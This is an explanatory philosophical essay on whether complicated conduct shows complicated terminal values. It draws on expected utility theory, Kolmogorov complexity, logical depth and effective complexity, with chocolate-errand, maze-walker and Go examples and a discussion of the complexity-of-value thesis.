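# Does complicated action show that a person's or machine's ultimate values are complicated?

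## Ends, means and what can be complex

In ethics and decision theory, a *terminal value* is something an agent values for its own sake. An *instrumental value* is something the agent values only because it expects it to lead to something else it values. People do complicated things in pursuit of their terminal values, from running errands to building legal systems, and a machine may also pursue a goal in complicated ways. Whether such conduct shows that the values behind it are complicated is a separate question from whether human terminal values are in fact complicated. A person can believe that human terminal values are complicated and still reject the inference from conduct.

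Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rational decision-making, opens his essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) with the example of someone who wants chocolate. A supermarket a mile to the south has some. Going there means driving, driving means getting into the car, and getting into the car requires the keys, so the person puts them in a pocket. The person then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, takes the keys back out, and phones for a chocolate pizza.

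Over a quarter of an hour, this person wanted a fairly long list of things: keys, an open car door, a road south, a telephone. They wanted each one only as a means of getting chocolate. Once the supermarket stopped being a way to get it, they lost interest in the keys within seconds, though they wanted chocolate as much as before.

### Terminal and instrumental value

Philosophers more often use "intrinsic" or "final" for what Yudkowsky calls "terminal" value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) lists several phrases that they have treated as equivalent: the value a thing has "in itself", "for its own sake", "as such" or "in its own right". In the entry's example, someone asks why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good for their needs to be met, perhaps because that brings them pleasure. If the person goes on to ask what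 is good about pleasure, the only answer left may be that it just is good, in which case its value does not derive from anything else. In the errand, the person may want the chocolate only as a means to the pleasure of eating it, which they want for its own sake.

The synonyms are not perfect. Christine Korsgaard argued in 1983 that philosophers had conflated two distinctions. Final value, which a thing has as an end, contrasts with instrumental value, which it has as a means. Intrinsic value, which depends only on a thing's internal properties, contrasts with extrinsic value, which depends on its relations to other things. The pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation might be good for its own sake, even though its value would depend on its history. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, also use "final" for the value a thing has as an end.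 Terminal value is final value in this sense, and it leaves open which properties the value depends on. *Terminal Value*, a wiki page for AI researchers by JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek, records another synonym, "supergoal", from Yudkowsky's early writing.

A person can value the same thing both as a means and as an end. Norva Lo, in the University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values*, gives the example of freedom, which someone may want as a means to happiness and also regardless of where it leads. Lo's tutorial also describes John, who plans to visit Mary. He hopes to borrow her car, but it is at the garage, and when he finds out he will have to make other plans for the weekend. He also hopes to play with her dog, whose company he wants for its own sake, and he will be very upset when he finds out that it died last week.

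This vocabulary covers both what an agent *does* value as an end and what *is* valuable as an end, which Lo defines separately. A person could crave fame for its own sake and still think it has no value beyond its uses. The inference from conduct is about what agents do value. Much of moral philosophy is instead about what is good, and its findings on that question bear on the inference only with a further argument that people value what is good, or would on reflection.

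### A formal sketch

English uses "want" for both ends and means. "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin" have the same form, but the speaker would stop wanting to give her penicillin on learning that it was poison. Yudkowsky raises a problem for the natural first definition, on which instrumental values depend on their expected consequences and terminal values do not. If saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, the speaker would grieve and let her die. The wish to save her therefore does depend on its consequences, yet it would be odd to conclude that the speaker had only ever wanted her alive as a means to something else.

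His remedy is to leave English behind and describe an ideal decision-maker, which needs only four elements:

- a list of possible *outcomes*: the sister lives, or the sister dies;
- a list of possible *actions*: give penicillin, or do not;
- a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies;
- a *conditional probability function*, which gives the probability of each outcome under each action.

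The agent then calculates the *expected utility* of each action. It multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

EU(action) = sum over all outcomes of U(outcome) × P(outcome given action)

| Action | Probability that she lives (utility 1) | Probability that she dies (utility 0) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give penicillin | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |
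| Do not give penicillin | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 |

The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, so it gives the penicillin. The utility function represents its terminal values. The black hole case is no longer a problem, because an outcome here includes everything that follows, so "she recovers and the Earth survives" and "she recovers and the Earth is destroyed" are separate outcomes with separate utilities. The sister's life can add to the utility of both, and in the second the loss of the Earth can outweigh it.

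Outcomes have utilities, while actions have expected utilities. The two are easy to confuse because both are numbers. In the example, 0.9 is an expected utility, calculated from the utilities of the outcomes and the agent's beliefs about what penicillin does. No outcome has a utility of 0.9. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the same distinction, describing outcomes as the objects of non-instrumental preferences and acts as the objects of instrumental ones.

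Yudkowsky uses the distinction to answer a familiar argument that everyone is selfish. A philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son really wants only her own happiness, which comes from believing that he is well. But a mother may give her life to push her son out of the path of a truck, and that will not make her happy. The philosopher replies that she must still have valued that choice above the others, but has now switched from outcomes to actions. An ideal agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so "she valued that choice most" is true whatever she does and gives no information about which outcomes she values. Anyone who infers values from behavior can make the same mistake. The agent in the penicillin case prefers giving the injection by 0.9 to 0.3, and an observer might well conclude that it values injections, but its utility function contains nothing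 about them.

An agent's actions depend on how much it values each outcome as well as how it ranks them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She assigns a utility of 5 to being dry but encumbered, 0 to being wet, and 10 to being dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so she takes it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the ranking would be the same, but taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so she would leave it. She would also leave it if she kept the original utilities but believed the chance of rain was 0.4, because leaving it would then have an expected utility of 6 and taking it 5. Someone who only sees her set out without the umbrella cannot tell whether her utilities or her beliefs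 have changed.

### Where instrumental values come from

So far the sketch contains no instrumental values. Actions lead directly to outcomes, with no intermediate states such as "having the car keys". This simplifies the sketch but would not work in practice. An action in the sketch can stand for a whole sequence of steps, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, and no real planner could score them one at a time.

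A workable planner has to represent how events cause other events, and this reintroduces instrumental values. Suppose that some state B tends to lead to C however the agent arrives at B. An agent that wants C can then settle on B first and look for an action that produces it. Sitting in the car is such a state, because it leads to the supermarket more or less regardless of how one got in. Yudkowsky regards instrumental value as only a shortcut in calculation, which a sensible agent drops where the regularity fails. For example, someone going to buy chocolate would not get into the car by tearing off the door with a steam shovel.

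A long list of instrumental values therefore adds nothing to the list of terminal ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a parallel point about goodness. It describes a chain from A to Z in which each item is good only because it leads to the next, and Z alone is good for its own sake. Finding a way to reach Z that skipped half the items would not change the amount of value in the world. Yudkowsky reports that people mistakenly suppose an agent whose only terminal value was spreading its genes would starve unless it also valued eating for its own sake. The agent would eat as a means to spreading its genes, just as the chocolate buyer opens the car door as a means to getting chocolate.

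Instrumental values therefore change with beliefs while terminal values stay the same. Suppose the agent comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure, so that the two rows of probabilities swap. Its utility function is unchanged, but it will now refuse the injection, because refusing has an expected utility of 0.9 and the injection has 0.3. Many public disputes have this structure. Two people who disagree about a gun ban may think each other evil even when they care equally about human lives and differ over whether a ban would raise or lower crime.

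People are not ideal decision-makers. According to *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, that theory is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but faces four serious challenges: infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. It also predicts many real choices wrongly. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek caution that nobody knows whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones, and some philosophers, including John Dewey, have doubted that there is a lasting distinction between ends and means. The sketch doesn't have to describe human psychology to be useful here. If the inference from complicated conduct to complicated values fails even for an agent whose values are listed in a separate and perfectly clear table,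 it cannot be valid for agents in general.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Comparing the complexity of someone's values with the complexity of what they do requires a measure that applies to both. The usual one takes its name from the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who proposed in 1965 to measure the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Hutter, in *Algorithmic complexity*, illustrates the idea with two strings of 32 digits:

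01010101010101010101010101010101

11001000011000011101111011101100

The phrase "16 repetitions of 01" fully describes the first string. The second presumably has no description shorter than the string itself. This difference grows with length, because a million patternless digits need about a million digits of description, while a million digits of the repeating pattern need hardly more words than 32 do.

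The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer print that string. The measure also applies to anything that someone can encode as a string or write as a program, including a utility function or a complete set of instructions for how to act. Hutter (2007) explains in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that switching to another computer changes K by at most a fixed amount, however long the string. That amount is negligible for very long objects, but for 32 digits it might outweigh everything else, which is one reason not to rely too heavily on small examples.

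K is the length of the program, regardless of how long it takes to run. It also depends on what information the computer already has. Hutter gives a conditional version, the length of the shortest program that produces one object when the computer has another object as input. This version matters especially for values, because a value's name can be short only because the reader already knows what it means. "Maximise happiness" is two words long for a reader who knows what happiness is. A program that started from nothing would need to include an account of happiness, which might be short or enormous, so the short name doesn't show that the value is simple.

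Two further properties limit what the measure can do. First, K is highest for completely random objects. A page of coin flips has a higher K than a page of Shakespeare of the same length, so a high K is no sign of depth or richness. The notebook page *Algorithmic Information Theory*, which shares its title with Hutter's guide, argues that K is a poor measure of complexity for this reason. Second, no program can calculate K for every object. One can only approach it from above. A short program that prints a string proves that K is no larger than the program's length, but a failed search for a short program proves very little. Someone who thinks that human values are simple could therefore in principle win the dispute by producing a short description that stands up to scrutiny, while someone who thinks they are complex has to argue indirectly.

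### Values, conduct and outcomes

A measure of complexity can be applied to an agent's values, to its conduct, and to the outcome it brings about. A loose remark such as "human beings are complicated" may be about any of the three.

| | In the formal sketch | In the chocolate errand |
|---|---|---|
| Values | The utility function | Eating chocolate |
| Conduct | The action the agent takes in each situation it may meet | Drive if the shop has chocolate, phone for pizza if it has none, and so on |
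| Outcome | The state or history of the world that results | The person has eaten chocolate, and everything else that happened along the way |

Conduct here includes both the steps the person actually took and what they would have done if the car had failed to start or the pizza service had not answered. A full description of it would be far longer than a record of one afternoon. (The technical literature calls conduct in this sense an agent's *policy*.) The *planner* is the procedure that turns values and beliefs into conduct. In the penicillin case it is the rule "take the action with the highest expected utility", but in a human being it is much less tidy.

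The outcome "the sister lives" has a very short description, but the world in which she lives contains every molecule of her and of everything else, and an exact account of even a lump of rock at that level would be immensely long. By that standard every outcome is complex, so calling one complex doesn't distinguish it from any other. A claim that an outcome is simple or complex needs to specify which features of the world it is about, such as the variety of lives in it.

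Two claims need testing. The first is that if an agent's conduct is complex, its terminal values are complex. A single agent with simple values and complex conduct would refute it. The second is that if an agent's terminal values are complex, the outcome it brings about will be complex. Refuting this would take an agent with complex values that produces a simple outcome, so a counterexample to the first claim need not help. People also hold the converse of the second claim, that a complex outcome must have complex values behind it, often without noticing the difference. Someone who expects an agent with one simple goal to produce a dull and uniform world is assuming that simple values can lead only to simple outcomes, which is equivalent to this converse.

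The complexity-of-value thesis is that human terminal values have no short description, such as a single rule or a small set of rules. It concerns only human values, not how those values show in conduct. If complex conduct does not show that values are complex, the thesis loses one argument that people have offered for it, but it may still be true.

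## Why complicated conduct can come from a simple goal

In Yudkowsky's example from *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an agent whose only terminal value is spreading its genes eats as a means to that end, much as a driver opens a car door. For the same reason, the agent would look for shelter, avoid predators, court mates, feed its children, and help its brothers and sisters, who carry many of the same genes. It would make clothes and store food in autumn if it lived in a cold country, but might do neither in a warm one. An observer could list dozens of things it seemed to care about, and one value, combined with the facts about bodies, winters and neighbors, would account for all of them. Giving it a terminal value for eating would make it worse at spreading its genes, because it would sometimes keep eating after the food stopped being useful.

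Herbert Simon makes the same point in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, with an ant crossing a beach shaped by wind and waves. The ant angles right to climb a small dune, goes around a pebble, stops to exchange information with another ant, and eventually gets home. Simon sketches its path and imagines showing the unlabeled drawing to a friend, who might take it for the track of a skier on a rocky slope, a boat tacking upwind among shoals, or a student searching for a geometry proof.

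The ant's path is irregular and hard to describe, but Simon attributes the irregularity to the beach. The ant knows roughly where home is but cannot foresee the obstacles, so it deals with each one as it comes. Another small creature with its home in the same place might well take a similar path. So might an ant-sized machine with a few simple rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going around anything it cannot cross.

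Simon calls this an empirical hypothesis, tested by seeing whether a few simple properties are enough to account for what the ant does. He then proposes the same hypothesis for human beings. He limits it to thinking, although he believes it holds for the whole person, and he counts the contents of memory as part of the environment.

Simon's qualification about memory matters for values because people learn many of their tastes and moral convictions and store them in memory. By his account, a person could have a huge number of learned goals and still count as a simple system in a complicated environment. He also takes a person's goals as given and expects behavior to reflect the outer environment in light of those goals. His hypothesis could therefore be true of human thinking whether a description of human goals would be long or short. The ant is an easier case because its only goal in the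 example is to get home.

Nobody disputes the goal of the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules fit on a page, but good play takes years to learn. Someone who didn't know the rules might think a strong player had many aims, such as occupying corners, keeping stones connected, and sometimes giving up a whole group. The player does each of these things to win. Each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which allows about 10^172 arrangements (the rules exclude some). A full description of the player's conduct would have to include a move for every position that could arise.

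### A bound on the complexity of conduct

Kolmogorov complexity, K, makes it possible to state what these cases have in common. Suppose that someone has a program that prints the agent's utility function, a second program that prints a description of its environment, and a third that is its planner. The description of the environment covers the situations the agent may meet and what each action would lead to. One can then write a longer program that contains all three. It runs the first two, feeds their results to the planner, and prints the action that the planner picks in every situation. This program prints the agent's conduct, and the shortest program that does so cannot be longer than this one. Therefore:

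K(conduct) ≤ K(values) + K(environment) + K(planner) + c

The constant c is the length of the instructions that join the pieces together, and it is the same for every agent.

A computer that reads three programs in a row has to know where each one stops, and marking the boundaries would add bits to the sum. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes the standard solution, a *prefix code*, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. The computer can then recognize the end of each codeword on reaching its last bit, without separators. The bound also follows from two general inequalities that Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) use in their proofs in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*. Up to a constant, describing one object never takes more bits than describing it together with another, and describing two objects together never takes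 more bits than describing one and then using it to help describe the other.

The derivation assumes that the agent's beliefs about its environment are true and that its planner is deterministic. If the agent has false beliefs, the description of the environment has to include them. If the planner uses random numbers, those numbers add a term to the right-hand side. Either addition allows more complicated conduct without any change in the agent's values.

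The complexity is often in the agent as well as the environment, because the agent has to store a picture of its environment, but this makes its beliefs complicated and not necessarily its values. A taxi driver who has memorized a city has very complicated beliefs about it, and may want to use the streets only to get passengers to their destinations.

Rearranging the bound gives the most that conduct can show about values:

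K(values) ≥ K(conduct) − K(environment) − K(planner) − c

Suppose that an agent's conduct takes 10,000 bits to describe, its environment 9,000 and its planner 2,000. The environment and planner together take more bits than the conduct, so the conduct's complexity sets no minimum on the complexity of the agent's values. If the environment took only 3,000 bits, the values would have to account for about 5,000. Complex conduct is therefore evidence of complex values only to the extent that the environment and the planner leave it unexplained.

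For human beings this version is nearly useless, because a person's environment includes languages, laws and other people, and subtracting all of that leaves nothing. A sharper version uses the conditional form of K. Give the computer the environment and the planner as input. A program for the values, with the fixed instructions, is then enough to print the conduct, so:

K(values) ≥ K(conduct, given environment and planner) − c

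This repaired form of the inference from conduct to values is valid but hard to use. An observer needs a description of the environment and independent knowledge of the planner. They then have to show that the conduct left unexplained by these two has no short description, and failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

### A maze with one hundred exits

Counting avoids that difficulty when the number of possible goals is small. For example, a maze on a 10-by-10 grid might have a trapdoor in one of its 100 squares as the only exit. Each of the ten rows has nine places where a wall could stand between neighboring squares, and so does each of the ten columns, which makes 180 possible interior walls. That allows 2^180 patterns, about 1.5 × 10^54, though the example leaves out those that seal off part of the maze.

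A walker in a maze of 100 squares wants only to get out. Its planner finds the shortest route from its current square to the exit and takes the first step, breaking ties in the order north, east, south, west. The walker's conduct can be written as a table with one move for each square, with "leave" as the entry for the exit. At two bits per direction, the table takes about 200 bits. The moves would look disorderly to someone without a map of the walls, because the walker goes west from one square and north from the next, and sometimes heads directly away from the exit to get around a wall.

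An observer who knows the maze's plan and the planner is uncertain only about the position of the exit. There are 100 possible positions and each produces one table, so there are at most 100 possible tables. According to Bédard, a choice among N possibilities carries at most log2(N) bits, which it reaches when all of them are equally likely. The whole table of 100 moves therefore carries at most log2(100), or roughly 6.6, bits of information about the walker's goal.

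*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) illustrates the general point with a source that can send only two messages. Each message can be arbitrarily long and patternless, but receiving it conveys at most one bit, because the receiver learns only which of the two was sent. The walker's table is likewise one of only 100 possible messages. It is long because the maze has many squares, and it looks disorderly because of the walls.

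The limit holds however cleverly an observer analyses the table. Bédard proves the *data processing inequality*, which says that if X affects Z only through Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does. Here X is the exit, Y is the table and Z is whatever the observer works out from the table. The *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) give a similar result for individual objects. No deterministic procedure can increase the information that one object holds about another by more than a constant, and a randomized procedure can do so only with negligible probability.

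The gap between conduct and goal widens as the maze grows:

| Squares along each side | Possible interior walls | Moves in the table | Most the table can carry about the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| 100 | 19,800 | 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,998,000 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |

Going from the smallest maze to the largest multiplies the number of moves by ten thousand and the information about the goal by three.

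The observer can still find out exactly what the walker wants, because the table contains "leave" at only one square. The 6.6 bits are enough to identify the goal because the goal is simple, regardless of how long the table is.

The figure depends on the assumption that the walker wants to reach one of the 100 squares. An observer who allowed any goal could suppose that the walker wanted to make exactly these 100 moves for their own sake, and that goal would take as long to describe as the table. Some walkers that produce the table may have that goal, but a walker with a very simple goal would produce the same table, and one such walker is enough to refute the claim that complex conduct requires complex values.

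### A walker that avoids shaded squares

Now suppose someone paints twenty of the squares gray. The paint does not block or slow anyone. A second walker goes around the gray squares wherever it can, even when this makes its route longer. Its table may match none of the 100 tables the exits can produce, and neither the walls nor the shortest-route planner explains the difference.

How much more the observer needs to know depends on how the walker picks out the squares it avoids. The paint is part of the maze, so the observer already knows which squares are gray and only needs to be told that this walker avoids them. With 100 exits and a yes or no about gray, there are 200 possible tables, and the ceiling rises from 6.6 bits to 7.6. That extra bit may change dozens of moves. If the twenty squares had nothing in common, the observer would need a list of them. There are about 5.4 × 10^20 ways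 to choose twenty squares from a hundred, so the list could take up to 69 bits.

Something other than a wish to leave by the shortest route therefore affects the walker's route, but it need not be a terminal value. The walker may dislike gray squares for their own sake. It may wrongly believe that the floor is weak there. Or it may have learned to avoid gray squares in another maze, where they were traps, and kept the habit without any belief about this floor. The first explanation puts the leftover in the walker's values, the second in its beliefs and the third in its planner, and all three can produce the same table. Unless the observer knows the planner independently, the leftover gives a minimum only for the values, beliefs and planner combined. Whether any amount of further observation could divide that total among them is a separate question.

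Even if the walker dislikes gray for its own sake, its values are barely more complicated than those of a walker that only wants to leave. Conduct that the environment doesn't explain can show that an agent has another value, but that value may be very simple. The 69-bit list would be better evidence of complicated values if the observer could first rule out a complicated set of false beliefs or habits.

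### Looking complicated and taking long to describe

Perfect play at Go is also simple by the standard of Kolmogorov complexity. A short program could contain the rules and an instruction to examine every possible continuation, choose a move that leads to the best result the player can force, and break ties in a fixed order. Nobody could run this program to the end, but K doesn't depend on running time. A computer that had checked a billion billion positions every second since the beginning of the universe would have checked only about 4 × 10^35 of them, a tiny fraction of the total.

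In 2010, Wei Dai suggested on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, that complex values might lead to a simple future. In the debate below his post, one commenter thought the more common mistake was to see a complex outcome and assume complex values behind it. He pointed out that the goal of having as many offspring as possible can be stated in a few words and has led to immense diversity. His other example was the elaborate programs people have written to win at Go.

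Another participant asked whether he meant Kolmogorov complexity, because the best possible outcome under a simple goal would have little of it. He accepted that measure but denied that the outcome would score low on it. Their example was an agent that wants to fill the universe with "orgasmium", an imaginary material that only experiences pleasure. He said this agent would have to master interstellar travel, nuclear fusion and molecular technology, and defeat any civilization that stood in its way.

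His critics replied that he was confusing things that look complicated with things that take long to describe. Their example was the Mandelbrot set, a geometrical figure whose edge shows new swirls and filaments at every magnification. Yudkowsky explains in *Complexity and Intelligence* that the set counts as simple because one very simple equation defines it. Picking out a particular swirl takes more information, because one also has to say where to look. *Algorithmic complexity*, a page on the reference website Arbital, gives the corollary that a piece of a large object can have a higher K than the whole. The same is true of the walker's moves in the maze. A short program could print the moves for every possible 10-by-10 maze by listing the mazes and running the planner on each. Printing the moves for one particular maze may require describing its walls, which can take up to 180 bits.

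The critics also gave a general argument. Given a finite set of possible outcomes and a utility function that scores them, a program can score every outcome and print the best one. The K of that outcome is therefore at most the K of the set plus the K of the utility function plus a constant. This is the earlier bound on conduct applied to outcomes, with exhaustive search as the planner. If the set and the utility function both have short descriptions, so does the best outcome, however intricate it looks.

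The argument is sound, but it covers less than its defenders first claimed. One of them wrote that simple problems never have complex solutions. A critic replied by asking for a root of y = sin(x), a number at which the sine is zero. Every whole multiple of π is a root. Zero takes almost no description, but a multiple picked at random from those with a million-digit multiplier would take more than three million bits to specify. The critic then restated the claim as "no simple problem has *only* complex solutions." Exhaustive search with a fixed rule for ties always reaches a solution that is short to describe, but an agent that settles ties in some other way may reach one that needs a long description.

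A second difficulty is that a simple design may take too long to work. When the defender of complex outcomes challenged the others to say how an agent would conquer a galaxy, one suggested building AIXItl, a theoretical design that is short to describe but relies on an enormous search through possible programs. The defender replied that to work in a reasonable time, it would need much more than the short design, such as shortcuts and rules of thumb, which would add to its complexity. A real civilization that had spread across a galaxy would also take many bits to describe, and he said those bits "will have come from the galaxy", since its history would depend on where the stars and planets happened to be.

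This answer is right about real agents and consistent with the bound. The shortcuts are part of the planner and the positions of the stars are part of the environment, so neither makes the goal's description longer. The critics showed that, given a simple set of outcomes and unlimited time, a simple goal has at least one best outcome with a short description. He showed that an agent with limited time, starting from a particular place, may bring about an outcome that takes very long to describe. In either case, a complicated outcome is not evidence of a complicated goal.

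### Logical depth and effective complexity

The commenters disagreed partly because K doesn't match what people usually mean by complexity. Interstellar travel seems complex in a way that a random string of digits does not, yet K is highest for the random string. Two other measures come closer, and each captures part of what the commenters were arguing about.

In *Complexity in the Universe*, Charles Bennett recommends *logical depth* as a measure of complexity. It is roughly the number of computational steps in an object's most plausible history. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because no program much shorter than the list of tosses can print them, and copying out the list is quick. The second million digits of π may be deep, though Bennett notes that nobody has proved this. They look random, but a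 short program can produce them by calculating π and discarding the first million digits, which takes a long time.

In his later essay, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012), he defines depth with two numbers. An object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps could be made at least *s* bits shorter. The unnecessary bits are like arbitrary assumptions in an explanation, so every quick explanation of a deep object is contrived. A fossil is deep because any explanation that leaves out a long evolution would have to assume the fossil's details one by one.

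Bennett's thought experiment about the history of the Earth shows how depth differs from Kolmogorov complexity (K). Suppose a deterministic program that imitates chance had produced every accident in that history. The living things at the end would have very low K, because a short program would generate the entire history, but their depth would be about the same as it is now. The orgasmium agent's technology could likewise be short to describe in principle but take an immense amount of computation to produce. The side that listed fusion and interstellar travel was close to talking about depth, while the side that replied that "complex" does not mean "difficult" was close to talking about K.

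Deep conduct does not show that an agent's values are deep, either. Bennett's *slow growth law* states that a fast deterministic process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast process involving chance can do so only with low probability. If an agent's conduct is deep, a long computation must have taken place somewhere. For a Go player, it may have taken place during the game, over years of practice, or in the evolution of the human brain, while the goal of winning stayed shallow.

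The physicist Murray Gell-Mann developed the other measure, *effective complexity*, with Seth Lloyd. In *Simplicity and Complexity* (2001), Gell-Mann defines it as the length of the shortest description of a thing's regularities, leaving out whatever is random or incidental. For example, a hand-painted necktie with an elaborate pattern has much more effective complexity than one with repeated stripes in three colors, and soup stains on either tie do not count. He concedes that the choice of what to leave out is partly subjective, since a dry cleaner would treat the stains as the regularity and the pattern as incidental.

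Ay and colleagues make the idea precise. They treat a theory of some data as a probability distribution over everything that might have occurred. A good theory must make the actual data typical and keep the sum of its K and its entropy low. Entropy measures how much the theory leaves to chance. The effective complexity of the data is the K of the simplest theory that meets both conditions. For a million coin tosses, the theory "all strings of a million digits are equally likely" meets them. It leaves a million bits to chance but is very short, so random strings have almost no effective complexity. Ay and colleagues also connect effective complexity to depth by proving that once a string's effective complexity passes a certain threshold, computing the string from a short description must take an astronomically long time.

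Gell-Mann thinks that most of the effective complexity around us comes from *frozen accidents*, chance events that could have gone otherwise and that produced lasting regularities. One probable example is that living things use right-handed sugars and left-handed amino acids. A civilization spreading through a real galaxy would pick up such accidents as it spread, so it could have high effective complexity as well as great depth, whatever its original goal was. Everyday conduct picks up regularities from its surroundings in the same way. Gell-Mann counts the United States tax code as complex, and a person whose only aim in filling out a tax return is to pay as little as the law allows will produce a complicated return because the code is complicated.

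Gell-Mann recalls that when he was a graduate student, around 1950, the energy levels of atomic nuclei seemed to require extremely complex laws. Physicists now believe that two fairly simple theories, of the strong nuclear force and of electromagnetism, give those levels to an excellent approximation. The calculations are so long that even the computers of 2001 could not carry them out properly. The energy levels therefore have very little effective complexity, because the laws behind them are simple, and great logical depth, because deriving them from those laws takes so much computation. Gell-Mann remarks that the two are often hard to tell apart. Someone watching an agent act has the same difficulty, since complicated conduct could come from complicated values or from long calculation in pursuit of a simple goal.

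### What the argument leaves open

The gene-spreader and the maze walker have simple values by stipulation. They show that simple values can produce complicated conduct, but they aren't evidence that any person or actual animal has simple values. The physicists had to find simple laws and test their predictions, not just show that such laws were possible, and anyone who claims that human values are simple would have to do something similar.

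The rearranged bound gives only a minimum for the complexity of an agent's values, so conduct cannot show that values are simple. Suppose a third walker in the maze cares about ten thousand pieces of music, each to a different degree and for its own sake. There is no music in the maze, so the walker wants to get out to hear some. It takes the shortest route to the trapdoor, and its table of moves is identical to that of the walker that wants only to leave.

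## The case that human terminal values are complex

Anyone who thinks human terminal values are complicated needs better evidence than complicated behavior, because someone who loves ten thousand pieces of music takes the same route out of a maze as someone who only wants to leave. The best-known defenders of the view accept this. The LessWrong wiki grants that simple rules account for many human choices, since the desire to survive produces innumerable actions and subgoals by itself. It claims that people also want many other things for their own sake, and that no handful of simple rules sums them all up.

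Arbital's *Complexity of value* (2016), which Yudkowsky edited with others, considers a machine that can never consult people after someone has written down its complete goals. It claims that no short set of goals would lead such a machine to produce acceptable results for people. This version of the thesis excludes what Yudkowsky calls "meta" solutions, such as telling the machine to work out what people want and do that. Such an instruction is short only because the machine has to find the content of the values elsewhere.

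Arbital also excludes descriptions that nobody could use. A fairly simple program might in principle pick out human values by replaying evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it produced one much like humanity. If such a program existed, human values would have low Kolmogorov complexity, though they would be very deep in Bennett's sense. The thesis is therefore slightly weaker than its usual slogan, since it claims only that human values have no short description that anyone could feasibly and ethically use.

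### Frankena's list

Both wikis start from a list in William Frankena's moral philosophy textbook *Ethics* (1973). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the list one of the most comprehensive of its kind. The list includes life, consciousness and activity; health and strength; pleasure, happiness and contentment; truth, knowledge and wisdom; beauty and the experience of it; virtue; love, friendship and cooperation; a just distribution of goods and evils; harmony in one's own life; power and achievement; self-expression; freedom; peace and security; adventure and novelty; and a good reputation. Frankena sets it out in eighteen lines and notes that the entries overlap and others could be added.

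Defenders of complex values cite William Frankena's list as a list of what many people and cultures seem to value for its own sake, and one wiki page reprints it under the title *William Frankena's list of terminal values*. Frankena, however, was collecting the candidates that philosophers such as Plato, Henry Sidgwick, G. E. Moore and W. D. Ross considered when they asked what it is rational to desire for its own sake. His list is a set of proposals about what is good and isn't based on a survey of what people value. Using it as evidence of what people value requires assuming that they value the things on it, which is plausible for most of the entries.

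Frankena's own conclusion was also shorter than the list. He thought every entry could stay, provided that the good lay in experiencing it, so a truth nobody knows has no value in itself. Apart from the entries about the overall pattern of a life, he held that the items are good because of some kind of satisfaction and some kind of excellence. But he distinguished pleasure, happiness, contentment and beatitude as kinds of satisfaction that no common scale can measure, and he thought that excellence follows different standards in athletics, art, science and morality. His theory is therefore short only if those standards can be stated briefly.

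### The third-alternative test

One way to shorten the list is to argue that people want most of the entries only as means to one of the others. Freedom tends to make people happier, so perhaps they want it for that reason alone. Arbital answers such arguments by looking for a third alternative, some way of getting happiness that does not go through freedom. The test has four steps:

1. Suppose that people want freedom only as a means to happiness. They then have no reason to keep it where something else would produce more happiness, just as the chocolate buyer had no use for the car keys once the supermarket had no chocolate.
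2. Imagine an agent that wants only happiness and has very little power. It can nudge a society toward freedom or leave things alone. A little more freedom makes people a little happier, so it gives the nudge, as someone who loved freedom would.
3. Now make the agent immensely powerful. According to Arbital, the outcome it would like best is a large number of brains running at maximum happiness. It would not bother to make them free, because freedom would add nothing.
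4. Ask whether people would accept this outcome. If they object although it contains as much happiness as possible, they care about something besides happiness.

The second step explains why everyday behavior is poor evidence of how complex people's terminal values are. People and governments have limited power, and within those limits freedom, happiness, friendship and knowledge often go together, so someone who wanted only one of them would often promote the others. The test separates these values by using choices that nobody has yet faced, and it requires no assumption about how complicated human action is.

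As Arbital presents it, though, the test does not isolate freedom. The brains in the third step also lack friends, adventures and any knowledge of the world, and someone who objects to that outcome might be objecting to any of these losses. A cleaner version would compare two outcomes that differ only in freedom. Testing the whole list would take many such comparisons, because eighteen entries give 306 claims of the form "people want this one only for the sake of that one", and more if an entry can serve several others at once. The test is also only as reliable as people's reactions to very strange cases, of which the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine" is the most famous.

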